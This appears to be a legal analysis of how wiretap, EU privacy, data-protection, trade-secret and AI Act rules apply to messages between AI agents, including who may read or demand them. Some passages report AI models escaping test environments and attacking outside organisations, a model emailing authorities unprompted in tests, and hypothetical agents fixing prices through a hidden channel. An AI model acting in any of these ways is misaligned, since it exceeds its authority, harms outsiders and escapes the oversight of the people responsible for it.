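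It's less clear how the Act treats a company that hosts an agent's model. The Act protects material that customers give to a public storage or processing service, which could describe a model host, but only if the host isn't permitted to access the contents to provide other services. Judging by this wording, a host whose terms let it train models on the manufacturer's requests might fall outside the protection.

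Both Acts allow anyone to access messages on a system "configured" so that they are readily accessible to the general public. It is unclear whether this covers the private conversations in Moltbook's exposed database. Anyone could read them, but only because the owner made a mistake, and a court might not treat that mistake as a decision to make the messages public.

### States that require everyone's consent

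California and about ten other states require consent from every party, at least for some kinds of communication. Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, section 631 forbids reading a message in transit without everyone's consent, and section 632 forbids recording a confidential communication without that consent. Section 638.51 restricts devices that collect metadata. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation, so total liability can be large for a vendor that handles thousands of conversations.

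The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967, and courts disagree about how to apply it online. One federal judge called doing so "virtually impossible" and asked the legislature to clarify the law, the National Law Review reports. Another ruled in December 2025 that the Act's ban on reading messages covers internet communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty*.

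The legislature then changed only the part about metadata. An early version of its bill, SB 690, exempted businesses that intercept messages for a commercial purpose. A California Assembly committee analysis (2026) called this too blunt because it could protect companies that had seriously violated people's privacy. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* explains that the version that passed leaves lawsuits against private businesses under section 638.51 to the state's attorney general. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) lists the bill as signed. The change reduces the risk of private lawsuits for a relay that logs metadata, but not for a vendor that reads content.

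The manufacturer can read its own agent's messages in California too. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, confirmed in a 2025 case about Papa John's website that only a third party can eavesdrop. Whether the manufacturer can keep a log is slightly less certain, because section 632 also applies to parties who record their own conversations. But that section protects only confidential communications, and a California appeals court has found that people who chat by text online should expect the other side to have a record. Since an A2A task keeps a history of its messages by design, the manufacturer can probably save the text without asking the supplier.

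### Who is the party when software does the talking

When two programs exchange messages, applying any rule about "parties" requires deciding who the parties are. The agent itself is unlikely to qualify, because the Wiretap Act defines a person as an individual, a company or a similar body. If a manufacturer runs its own agent, the manufacturer is the obvious party. If it rents an agent that a vendor operates, the vendor could count as a second party, part of the manufacturer's equipment, or an eavesdropper.

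*Ambriz v. Google* is the leading case on such vendors. Google sells call-centre software that can answer callers itself or transcribe a call and suggest replies to human staff. Callers sued, saying they hadn't consented to Google listening. A federal court in California dismissed their first complaint but allowed a revised one to proceed in February 2025. Google argued that its software had done the listening and wasn't a "person". The court replied that Google is a person and had acted through its technology, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025).

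The court also had to choose between two tests for whether a vendor is a third party:

- **The extension test.** A vendor is a third party only if it uses the messages for its own purposes. Otherwise it is an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder the customer owns.
- **The capability test.** A vendor is a third party if it could use the messages for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

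The court chose the capability test because another clause of section 631 already covers the use of intercepted messages. Google's terms allowed it to use call data with the business customer's permission, which was enough to suggest that it had the capability. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) notes that the court also rejected Google's defence that it hadn't trained its models on the calls.

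In August 2025 another federal court applied the capability test to software that took part in the conversation. A woman ordered a pizza from Domino's by phone, believing she was speaking to an employee. She was talking to an AI system run by ConverseNow, which allegedly recorded her name, address and card details. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the court let her claims proceed. If that reasoning holds, operating an agent doesn't make a vendor a party to the agent's conversations.

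The Ninth Circuit came closer to the opposite view two months later. People who had installed a security extension in their browsers sued its maker, Gen Digital, for intercepting their communications with search engines. The court upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs had failed to allege that Gen Digital wasn't a party to those communications, and had described themselves as its users. In *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception*, Joachim (2025) sees the ruling as support for companies that own or operate the technology at issue.

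The two cases are easier to reconcile if it matters who chose the vendor. The browser users had installed Gen Digital's software, but the pizza customer hadn't chosen ConverseNow. In the bracket negotiation, a manufacturer that rents its agent is like the browser users and would struggle to sue its vendor. The supplier would have a better claim because it never agreed to deal with that vendor.

Other rulings in California have mostly gone against vendors. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 decision that applied the capability test to Invoca, which analyses customers' calls to businesses. In August 2026 a judge let claims proceed against Otter.ai, a service that transcribes meetings. Otter had argued that it acts only for the account holder or meeting host, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy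 Claims Against AI Note-Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that claims under the federal Wiretap Act also survived, so a vendor can't assume that its customer's consent will end a federal case early.

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an Illinois court decided in January 2026 that federal law protected the phone company RingCentral, which had transcribed and analysed patients' calls to a dentist without their consent. The court found that this was part of RingCentral's ordinary course of business because the company sold an AI-powered phone service. It treated improving the AI with call data as at least incidental to that service (Cahoy, 2026, *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*). The precedent is worrying for firms that use relays, because a relay's operator could widen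 its legal right to read messages by advertising message analysis as a feature.

These are early rulings on whether complaints could proceed, and proving a claim is harder. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim because the evidence showed at most that a chat vendor could read messages, not that it had read them in transit, according to Mayer Brown (2025). People who sued Google over Gemini's access to their email and chats had to revise their complaint because it didn't specify what data Google had accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

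A model host may have a defence that call-centre vendors lack. ConverseNow allegedly routed the customer's call through its servers, so it received her words as she spoke them. In AgentMesh, the manufacturer's software receives the supplier's message, decrypts it and sends its own request to the host. The host could argue that it is the recipient of that request and intercepted nothing. No court seems to have considered this argument in a case about agents.

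A relay operator that uses end-to-end encryption has a simpler defence under the capability test, because it can't use messages it can't read. A contract that forbids the vendor from using the messages is weaker protection, since a court might still find the vendor capable of using them. California's law may therefore give relay operators a financial reason to adopt end-to-end encryption.

A vendor that avoids an eavesdropping claim by calling itself a party to its customers' messages may then be free to disclose what it received, because the bans on divulging messages don't apply to a provider's own correspondence. Firms that rent agents should therefore limit disclosure by contract rather than rely on the Stored Communications Act to prevent it.

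The safest course is to get the supplier's consent before the negotiation starts. The manufacturer could name its vendor and auditor in its first message, and the supplier's agent could accept. A federal law on electronic signatures recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents" whose actions are legally attributable to the person they bind. Consent to monitoring probably works the same way, but this is an inference. The inference would be weaker if the supplier had never authorised its agent to consent to monitoring.

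Here is how the American rules apply if the supplier is in California.

| Who reads the messages | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, running its own agent | Lawful, as a party (settled) | Lawful to read (settled) and probably to log (inference) |
| A vendor that operates a rented agent | Generally lawful with the manufacturer's consent (settled for other vendors, inference for agents) | May need the supplier's consent too (disputed) |
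| A relay with transport encryption | Only as its service or protection requires, but *Lisota* reads "service" broadly (disputed) | Reading for its own purposes needs both firms' consent (inference) |
| A relay with end-to-end encryption | Probably acquires no contents (inference) | Probably not an eavesdropper (inference) |
| The manufacturer's auditor, watching live | Lawful with the manufacturer's consent (settled) | May need the supplier's consent too (disputed) |
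| The manufacturer's auditor, reading a saved log | Lawful with the manufacturer's consent (settled) | Probably lawful, since nothing is in transit (inference) |

### Confidentiality of communications in the EU

Article 5(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002, requires member states to ban anyone other than the users from intercepting, storing or monitoring communications. Outsiders need the users' consent or a law that authorises the interception, such as the temporary exemption for abuse scanning. The rule protects metadata as well as content, so it's broader than the Wiretap Act's ban, but it may not apply to a relay between two companies' agents.

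The rule covers communications over public networks and publicly available communications services. Since December 2020, those services have included "interpersonal communications services", such as email and messaging apps. The European Electronic Communications Code defines these as services that let a finite number of persons exchange information directly and interactively. An explanatory passage in the Code, which guides courts but doesn't bind them, limits "persons" to natural persons (humans). Communications involving a company count if a human acts on its behalf or takes part on at least one side.

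When the buying agent negotiates with the selling agent, no human writes the messages or reads them in transit. The manufacturer could argue that the employee who instructed the agent was acting on the company's behalf, but that stretches the law's wording. The argument is stronger for a citizen's agent that discusses a medical claim with an insurer, because the citizen is involved on one side. A relay that carries both kinds of traffic would be wise to treat all of it as protected.

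The law also covers services that mainly convey signals, including transmission services for machines. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Gmail wasn't such a service, because internet access providers do most of the conveying. A relay that runs over the ordinary internet is much like Gmail in this respect. The access providers are clearly covered, so tapping the cable between the agents is illegal without legal authority. It is much less certain whether Article 5(1) allows the relay's own staff to read the messages.

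In 2017, the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive, which would have extended the principle of confidentiality to the transmission of machine-to-machine communications. The member states' 2021 version described these as automated transfers between devices or software applications with little or no human involvement, which fits AI agents well. But that version generally treated companies that run such services on top of a network as customers whose own messages deserve protection, so it might not have imposed duties on a relay. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

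The operator's position is easier because the manufacturer takes part in the exchange. Article 5(2) also permits legally authorised recording in the course of lawful business to provide evidence of a commercial transaction, though national law determines what counts as authorised. An auditor who joins the MLS group openly, with both firms' agreement, should have the necessary consent. If the relay secretly copied messages to an auditor at the manufacturer's request, the copying would probably be unlawful wherever Article 5(1) applies, because the other firm hadn't agreed. The conclusions about the auditor and the relay are inferences.

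### Personal data and employees

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the message. A drawing of a bracket normally contains none, but the file might name the engineer who drew it, and a delivery arrangement might include a driver's phone number. A citizen's medical claim consists almost entirely of personal data, including health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

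Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in incompatible ways, collect no more than it needs, and keep it no longer than necessary. A manufacturer that logs negotiations to check its purchases therefore can't automatically use the engineer's name in a performance review. An auditor checking prices should receive a copy of the log without the driver's number. These principles are settled, but how long a company may keep a particular log depends on the case.

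Chapman connects the purpose and expiry fields in his signed messages to these limits. The fields could help software delete messages on time, but he acknowledges that they don't amount to compliance. One reason is that the purposes in his examples, such as "coordination:proposal", describe the type of message rather than what the recipient may do with a name or phone number inside it, so a firm would need more specific labels.

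The GDPR gives the three readers different duties. The manufacturer decides why and how to process the data, which makes it a "controller" with the main responsibility. The relay is usually a "processor" that must follow the manufacturer's instructions, but it becomes a controller if it uses messages to train its own models. An independent auditor that decides for itself what to examine is probably a controller too. Each controller needs a legal basis for processing the data, and for company logs this is often a legitimate interest that the individuals' rights don't override.

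End-to-end encryption may reduce the relay's duties. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that data with the names removed isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The same reasoning could apply to ciphertext that the relay can't decrypt. But the relay's metadata could still identify a person, particularly if a citizen's agent has its own address.

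Employers also have to respect their staff's privacy. The main case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in 2007 and produced a 45-page transcript, which included intimate conversations with his brother and fiancée. It then dismissed him for using company equipment for private purposes.

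The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. They hadn't properly examined whether the company had told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages. The court also expected national courts to consider how much the employer had read, whether its reasons justified reading content rather than just metadata, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what happened to the employee as a result. A company ban on private use can't reduce an employee's private social life at work to nothing.

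Messages that a buying agent writes to a supplier raise few of these concerns. But the manufacturer's logs may also contain what employees told the agent. If an employee asks the agent to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment, the request and the agent's message to the other firm could both reveal a health problem. *Bărbulescu* probably applies to such logs much as it does to chat messages. The manufacturer should tell its staff beforehand that it records the agent's conversations, and its auditor should use metadata or automated checks before reading the text.

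People who message an agent's user may not know that the agent is reading their messages. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* describes a person who sends an encrypted message to someone whose AI assistant can read the screen. The sender's privacy settings don't prevent this, and the sender can't detect it. Under the GDPR, the company behind the assistant may have duties to the sender as well as to its own user. A private individual who uses an assistant only at home is generally exempt.

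### Court orders for stored conversations

Privacy law limits what a company may do voluntarily, but a court can order it to keep and hand over stored text. Such orders can be broad, as in the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and companies that used OpenAI's API. OpenAI normally deletes API data after 30 days. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or companies with a "zero data retention" agreement. A user who objected that the order violated other people's privacy asked to join the case, but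 Wang refused. The duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

The second dispute was about whether OpenAI had to hand over logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the sample's limited size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order adequately protected users' privacy. He also distinguished the logs from secretly wiretapped phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI.

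Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent had used an OpenAI model in the summer of 2025 without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI would have had to preserve the supplier's offers because of a copyright dispute between other companies, even if both agents had used end-to-end encryption. The supplier hadn't given OpenAI anything and might not have known which model the manufacturer used. The later sample covered only consumer conversations, so it wouldn't have included the offers. A future court could order a different sample, and it's unclear how much weight it would give to the interests of a supplier that hadn't chosen the host.

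Removing names would also protect the supplier less than it protects most ChatGPT users, because a competitor might still recognise the part from its dimensions and the supplier from its delivery terms. A firm that worries about this can run the model itself or choose a host that keeps no text and so has none to hand over.

Courts can obtain the manufacturer's own log more directly. If the supplier sues over defective brackets, the manufacturer must produce the relevant messages in readable form, even if the log is encrypted. In American courts, it must also stop routine deletion once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and this duty overrides the expiry dates in Chapman's messages.

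## Trade secrets and regulators' access

A firm can rarely refuse a regulator's request for its agent's messages on the grounds that they contain trade secrets. Trade-secret law mainly restricts competitors, former employees and other private parties, and separate rules require regulators to keep what they collect confidential. Those rules matter because a regulator that collects readable messages from many firms becomes another place from which the messages can be stolen.

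### What makes a message a trade secret

EU Directive 2016/943 and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't readily obtain it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

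The confidential drawing in the bracket negotiation could easily pass this test. But its protection is limited because both laws allow reverse engineering. Once the manufacturer sells products that contain the bracket, a competitor may buy one and measure the bracket. The tolerances and heat treatment would be harder to recover that way, so they may stay secret longer than the dimensions.

The price ceiling of €14 is less clearly a trade secret. The 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, excluded one-off facts such as the amount of a secret bid. The Defend Trade Secrets Act has no such exclusion and covers information with potential as well as actual value. The ceiling could therefore qualify while the manufacturer is still negotiating, since another supplier that knew it would have little reason to quote €13. Once the manufacturer signs a contract, the ceiling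 would probably lose most of its value.

Metadata can be a trade secret too. American courts have often protected customer lists, and a relay operator that sees whom the selling agent deals with can compile one even if it can't read the messages. The supplier therefore needs a confidentiality clause in its contract with the operator whether or not the agents use end-to-end encryption.

### Encryption as evidence of reasonable steps

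Neither law requires encryption. How much protection is reasonable depends on the value of the secret and the cost of protecting it. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a leading American case, a maker of printing presses had given drawings of machine parts to the outside shops that produced them. A lower court ruled that Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets. The appeals court reversed the ruling because Rockwell had shared the drawings for a limited purpose and under confidentiality agreements, and because stricter precautions would have had costs too.

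A firm can still lose protection through carelessness. In *Smash Franchise Partners v. Kanda Holdings* (2020), a Delaware court found that a company hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect its supposed secrets. The company had discussed them on Zoom calls, where it reused the same meeting code, set no password and didn't use the waiting room to screen people.

End-to-end encryption is good evidence of reasonable protection because it's cheap and prevents the relay from reading the messages. The manufacturer should keep a record that it was switched on, particularly with a system like SLIM, where the developer decides whether to use it for each session. The standard for reasonable protection may also rise. After the NSA's December 2026 advisory, a firm that keeps using 256-bit elliptic curves for years to protect a long-lived secret may find it harder to argue that its protection is reasonable.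 No court has considered that argument yet.

Encryption does not restrict what the recipient does with the drawing, however. A supplier that never promised to keep it confidential may be free to use it. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right. The buying agent should therefore get the selling agent to agree to confidentiality terms before it sends the drawing. The manufacturer should save that exchange, because forward secrecy prevents it from recovering the text from old ciphertext when it needs to prove in court what the supplier promised.

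Under transport encryption, a relay can read the messages, but this doesn't normally end a drawing's trade secret protection, since one intermediary's knowledge doesn't make the drawing generally known in the trade. If the relay's terms let it reuse content, or don't require it to keep content confidential, a competitor accused of theft could argue that the manufacturer hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep the drawing secret. The same applies to the company that hosts the agent's model. Auditors are a smaller risk because they usually have contractual or professional duties of confidentiality.

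### Regulators' demands and confidential reports

The Directive leaves in place any rule that requires firms to disclose information, including trade secrets, to public authorities for their official duties. It also treats acquiring a secret as lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. The American Act doesn't prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body. American courts don't recognise an absolute privilege for trade secrets, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979).

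A regulator's demand for access must be lawful, and a firm can contest one that exceeds the regulator's powers. The firm can also ask a court to limit who sees the material. A good trade-secret argument is more likely to change the conditions of disclosure than to prevent it.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A purchasing manager who finds a price-fixing offer in the buying agent's log could send it to the Justice Department even if the supplier had marked it confidential. The immunity also covers documents filed with a court under seal. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence.

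The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken company documents argued that he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the court didn't yet have the facts to decide whether this was true.

It's doubtful that the immunity covers a report that an agent sends on its own initiative, because the Act protects an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities about apparent fraud when instructed to act boldly. If the manufacturer's agent sent the supplier's offers to a competition authority unprompted, the manufacturer might have no immunity. The EU Directive's exception for revealing misconduct isn't restricted to individuals, but it requires the discloser to have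 acted to protect the general public interest. If an agent sent the report unprompted, a court would have to decide whose purpose counts.

### What authorities may demand under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, and over the systems that companies build from them. The Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems.

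In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and in deciding who receives public benefits. It also gave the AI Office wider powers over companies that build both a model and a system on top of it.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
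| 74 | Providers of high-risk systems | Access to documentation and training, validation and testing data; source code as a last resort | 2 August 2026, but most duties it would enforce start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 75a | Mainly providers whose systems use their own models | Inspections, copies of records, orders to retain data | 2 August 2026 |
| 78 | The authorities | Confidentiality, security and deletion | 2 August 2025 |
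| 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Access to the model for evaluation | 2 August 2026 |

The confidentiality rule in Article 78 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113, and the amendments didn't change this. However, the *Article 78* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start date as 2 August 2026.

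Article 74 is the least useful for reading agents' messages. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to check a high-risk system against the Act's technical requirements and other tests have failed or proved insufficient. Those requirements don't apply yet, so for now there is nothing to check. An agent that buys brackets isn't high-risk, but one that decides on disability benefits for a government office would be. From December 2027, systems like the benefits agent must be able to log events automatically, though the Act doesn't spell out that these logs must contain the full text of messages.

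Article 91 goes further, letting the European Commission request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a model provider complies. If an agent did something dangerous, the messages it exchanged at the time could well be necessary. But the Commission can send the request only to the model's provider. It could use Article 91 to get the bracket negotiation from a provider that hosts the manufacturer's model and has kept the text, but not from the manufacturer, the supplier or the relay.

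The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it obtained on request is insufficient. This is mainly a power to test the model rather than to read its past conversations. However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation also provides for sharing information in real time or near real time, but doesn't specify what kind of information.

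Employees with access to the hosting infrastructure might be able to read customers' live messages, so in principle the Commission could too. This would be hard to justify, because the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 2 of AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) leaves EU law on the confidentiality of communications in force. The Commission could usually achieve that purpose by testing its own agents talking to each other, without exposing anyone's negotiations.

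The implementing regulation lets the Commission order a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's own access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. There's a sensible reason for this, since a provider that could watch the tests might train its model to pass them. But it's worrying that the provider could then be unable to find out later whether an official had opened a customer's messages. The Commission could solve this by keeping its own log and letting a court or an independent auditor inspect it.

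The new Article 75a comes closest to giving regulators a power over messages. AI Office inspectors may enter business premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, and take copies. The Office can also order a company to retain data, which would stop it from deleting stored messages on schedule. If OpenAI supplies an agent built on its own model, the AI Office could use these powers on OpenAI. The manufacturer that uses the agent stays under national supervision. A relay that only forwards messages probably isn't covered, because it neither provides nor uses an AI system.

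These articles allow authorities to get readable text from companies that already have it. None of them bans end-to-end encryption or requires anyone to keep keys.

Regulators also police price-fixing mainly through laws other than the AI Act. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can inspect a suspected cartel member's premises and copy its business records in any medium, including an operator's log of its agent's messages. Article 74 of the AI Act does require national authorities to report annually anything they find that may interest competition authorities. It's less clear whether the AI Office can pass on what it finds in an inspection, because Article 75a restricts the use of that information to the purposes of the Act.

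### Duties of confidentiality

Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it adequately, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that these protections favour companies too much, because a company can obstruct access just by claiming that information is confidential. This is partly right, since a company can argue at length about what is "strictly necessary" and may benefit from the delay. But Article 78 mostly governs what authorities do with information once they have it, so it doesn't give companies a general right to withhold it.

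The implementing regulation of July 2026 also makes unsupported claims of confidentiality less effective in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document and to supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

The same regulation permits wider disclosure of some secrets. A company that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, so its outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read unredacted documents, including those from other firms. They must sign terms that forbid them to share the contents, even with their client. The Commission can also disclose a business secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the firm at least a week to object.

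If a provider under investigation handed over logs that included the supplier's offers, the Commission would have to inform the "originators" of the information that others may get access to it. The regulation doesn't define whether the originator is the supplier, which wrote the offers, or the provider, which submitted the logs, so the supplier might never find out that others may see its offers.

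### The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known inquiries under these powers concern agents that attacked outside organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

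The Commission had started asking developers for information by early September but didn't name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

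Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as one in service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

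Scannell's argument about the wording on testing is the more convincing one. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a stronger case if it relies on the provider's duty to assess and reduce serious risks, which applies throughout a model's life according to the Act's explanatory text. The Commission's announcement, as reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, includes loss of control among those risks. This argument would be easier to make about a model that the company also sold in the EU.

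As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January, and quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that it was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The inquiries are a good test of the Act's scope but not of encryption, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents and should already hold readable records of what the agents sent. If the Commission fails to get those records, the reason will be the law or the companies' reluctance. Records would be harder to get after an incident between two firms' encrypted agents, because the model provider might have only one side's messages, or none if the firm ran the model itself.

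The questions about monitoring could still affect encrypted agents. If the Commission concludes that providers must watch how customers use their models, a provider would have a reason to keep reading the text that agents submit and not to move its models into trusted execution environments, where it couldn't read it.

The Commission is unlikely to read much of this material itself. In June the AI Office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can draw on outside experts, including the 60 members of its scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), who have signed confidentiality declarations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

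### Penalties for unrecorded messages

American financial regulators let firms choose their messaging apps but penalise them for failing to keep the messages. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires securities dealers to keep, for at least three years, the business communications they send and receive. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has similar rules for derivatives.

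In December 2021 both agencies fined JPMorgan for failing to save business messages that employees had sent by WhatsApp, text and personal email. Supervisors who were supposed to enforce the rule had broken it too. The SEC said the missing messages had affected other investigations because JPMorgan couldn't produce them when asked. The agencies then looked for the same problem at other firms and found it at nearly all of them.

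| Round | SEC penalties | CFTC penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $125 million (JPMorgan) | $75 million (JPMorgan) | $200 million |
| September 2022 | $1.1 billion (16 firms) | $710 million (11 firms) | about $1.8 billion |
| August 2023 | $289 million (11 firms) | $260 million (4 firms) | $549 million |

The SEC collected about $393 million more from 26 firms in August 2024 and $63 million from 12 firms in January 2025. These five rounds total about $3 billion, not counting smaller cases.

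The breach in each case was the failure to keep records. Neither agency banned encryption. The SEC penalised business conducted by ordinary text message, which isn't end-to-end encrypted, just as it did business on WhatsApp. A bank may let its traders use an encrypted app if it captures and stores their messages at the endpoint.

For many years, the SEC also required a dealer that stored its records electronically to appoint an outside party with independent access, who promised to give the SEC the records if the dealer didn't. This served much the same purpose as splitting a log key among custodians. Since 2023, a senior executive of the dealer may take on this role instead.

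### A recording duty for agents

The SEC's rule covers communications relating to a dealer's business and makes no exception for messages written by software. A bank whose agent negotiates a trade with another bank's agent should therefore assume it has to keep the messages. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, reminded its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

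A recording duty suits agents better than people in some ways. A trader can pick up a private phone, and no bank can fully prevent it. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, complained in 2024 that the agency was punishing firms that had made reasonable efforts to comply. An operator can make its agent's software save every message before encrypting it, and can try to block every other route out. This won't always work, as the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments showed, but the operator should get a much more complete record than a bank can get of its staff's messages.

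The duty also makes some kinds of misconduct easier to prove. Suppose two suppliers' agents negotiate over brackets in a recorded channel and fix prices in a hidden one. A competition authority that discovers the hidden channel may struggle to prove what the agents agreed, because the keys are gone. If both suppliers had a duty to record all business messages, the authority would only have to prove that they had communicated without keeping a record, and the relay's metadata might be enough for that. The authority could also compare the two suppliers' logs, and a message that appears in only one would show that the other was incomplete.

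A penalty for a missing record works only if it is large enough. A cartel that earns €50 million from its secret prices would pay a €1 million fine for a lost log.

There are also good reasons not to apply such a rule to every company. Unlike a securities dealer, a small firm that makes brackets has no licence, does not expect inspections and has no compliance department, yet it would have to store years of readable messages containing its own and its customers' secrets. The recording rules were also designed for messages, but much of the most revealing evidence in the collusion experiments came from the agents' private reasoning. Recording that reasoning too would produce far more text, most of it irrelevant, and anyone who stole it could learn the firm's bargaining strategy.

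The case for a recording duty is strongest in industries that already have one, or where a few firms' agents set prices for a large market. Elsewhere, competition authorities can use narrower rules. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) updated their standard instructions to companies under investigation to state that the duty to preserve evidence covers disappearing messages. Under that duty, a bracket supplier would have to start saving its agent's messages only once it expected an investigation, so the authority would lose any messages deleted before then.

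Where a recording duty does apply, it gives auditors and regulators most of what they need without a key for anyone outside the firm.

### Leaks and public disclosure

Hackers have stolen confidential information from regulators before. In 2016 they broke into the SEC's filing system and took company announcements before publication. Traders used these to make at least $4.1 million by trading ahead of 157 earnings reports, according to SEC charges brought in 2019. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks, disclosed that intruders had read its officials' emails. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had access to about 150,000 messages over more than a year, and that JPMorgan and BNY then restricted the information they sent to the agency electronically. A breach can therefore make supervision harder, as well as harming the firms whose secrets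 are exposed.

Regulators may also have to disclose information. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For 45 years, many courts treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

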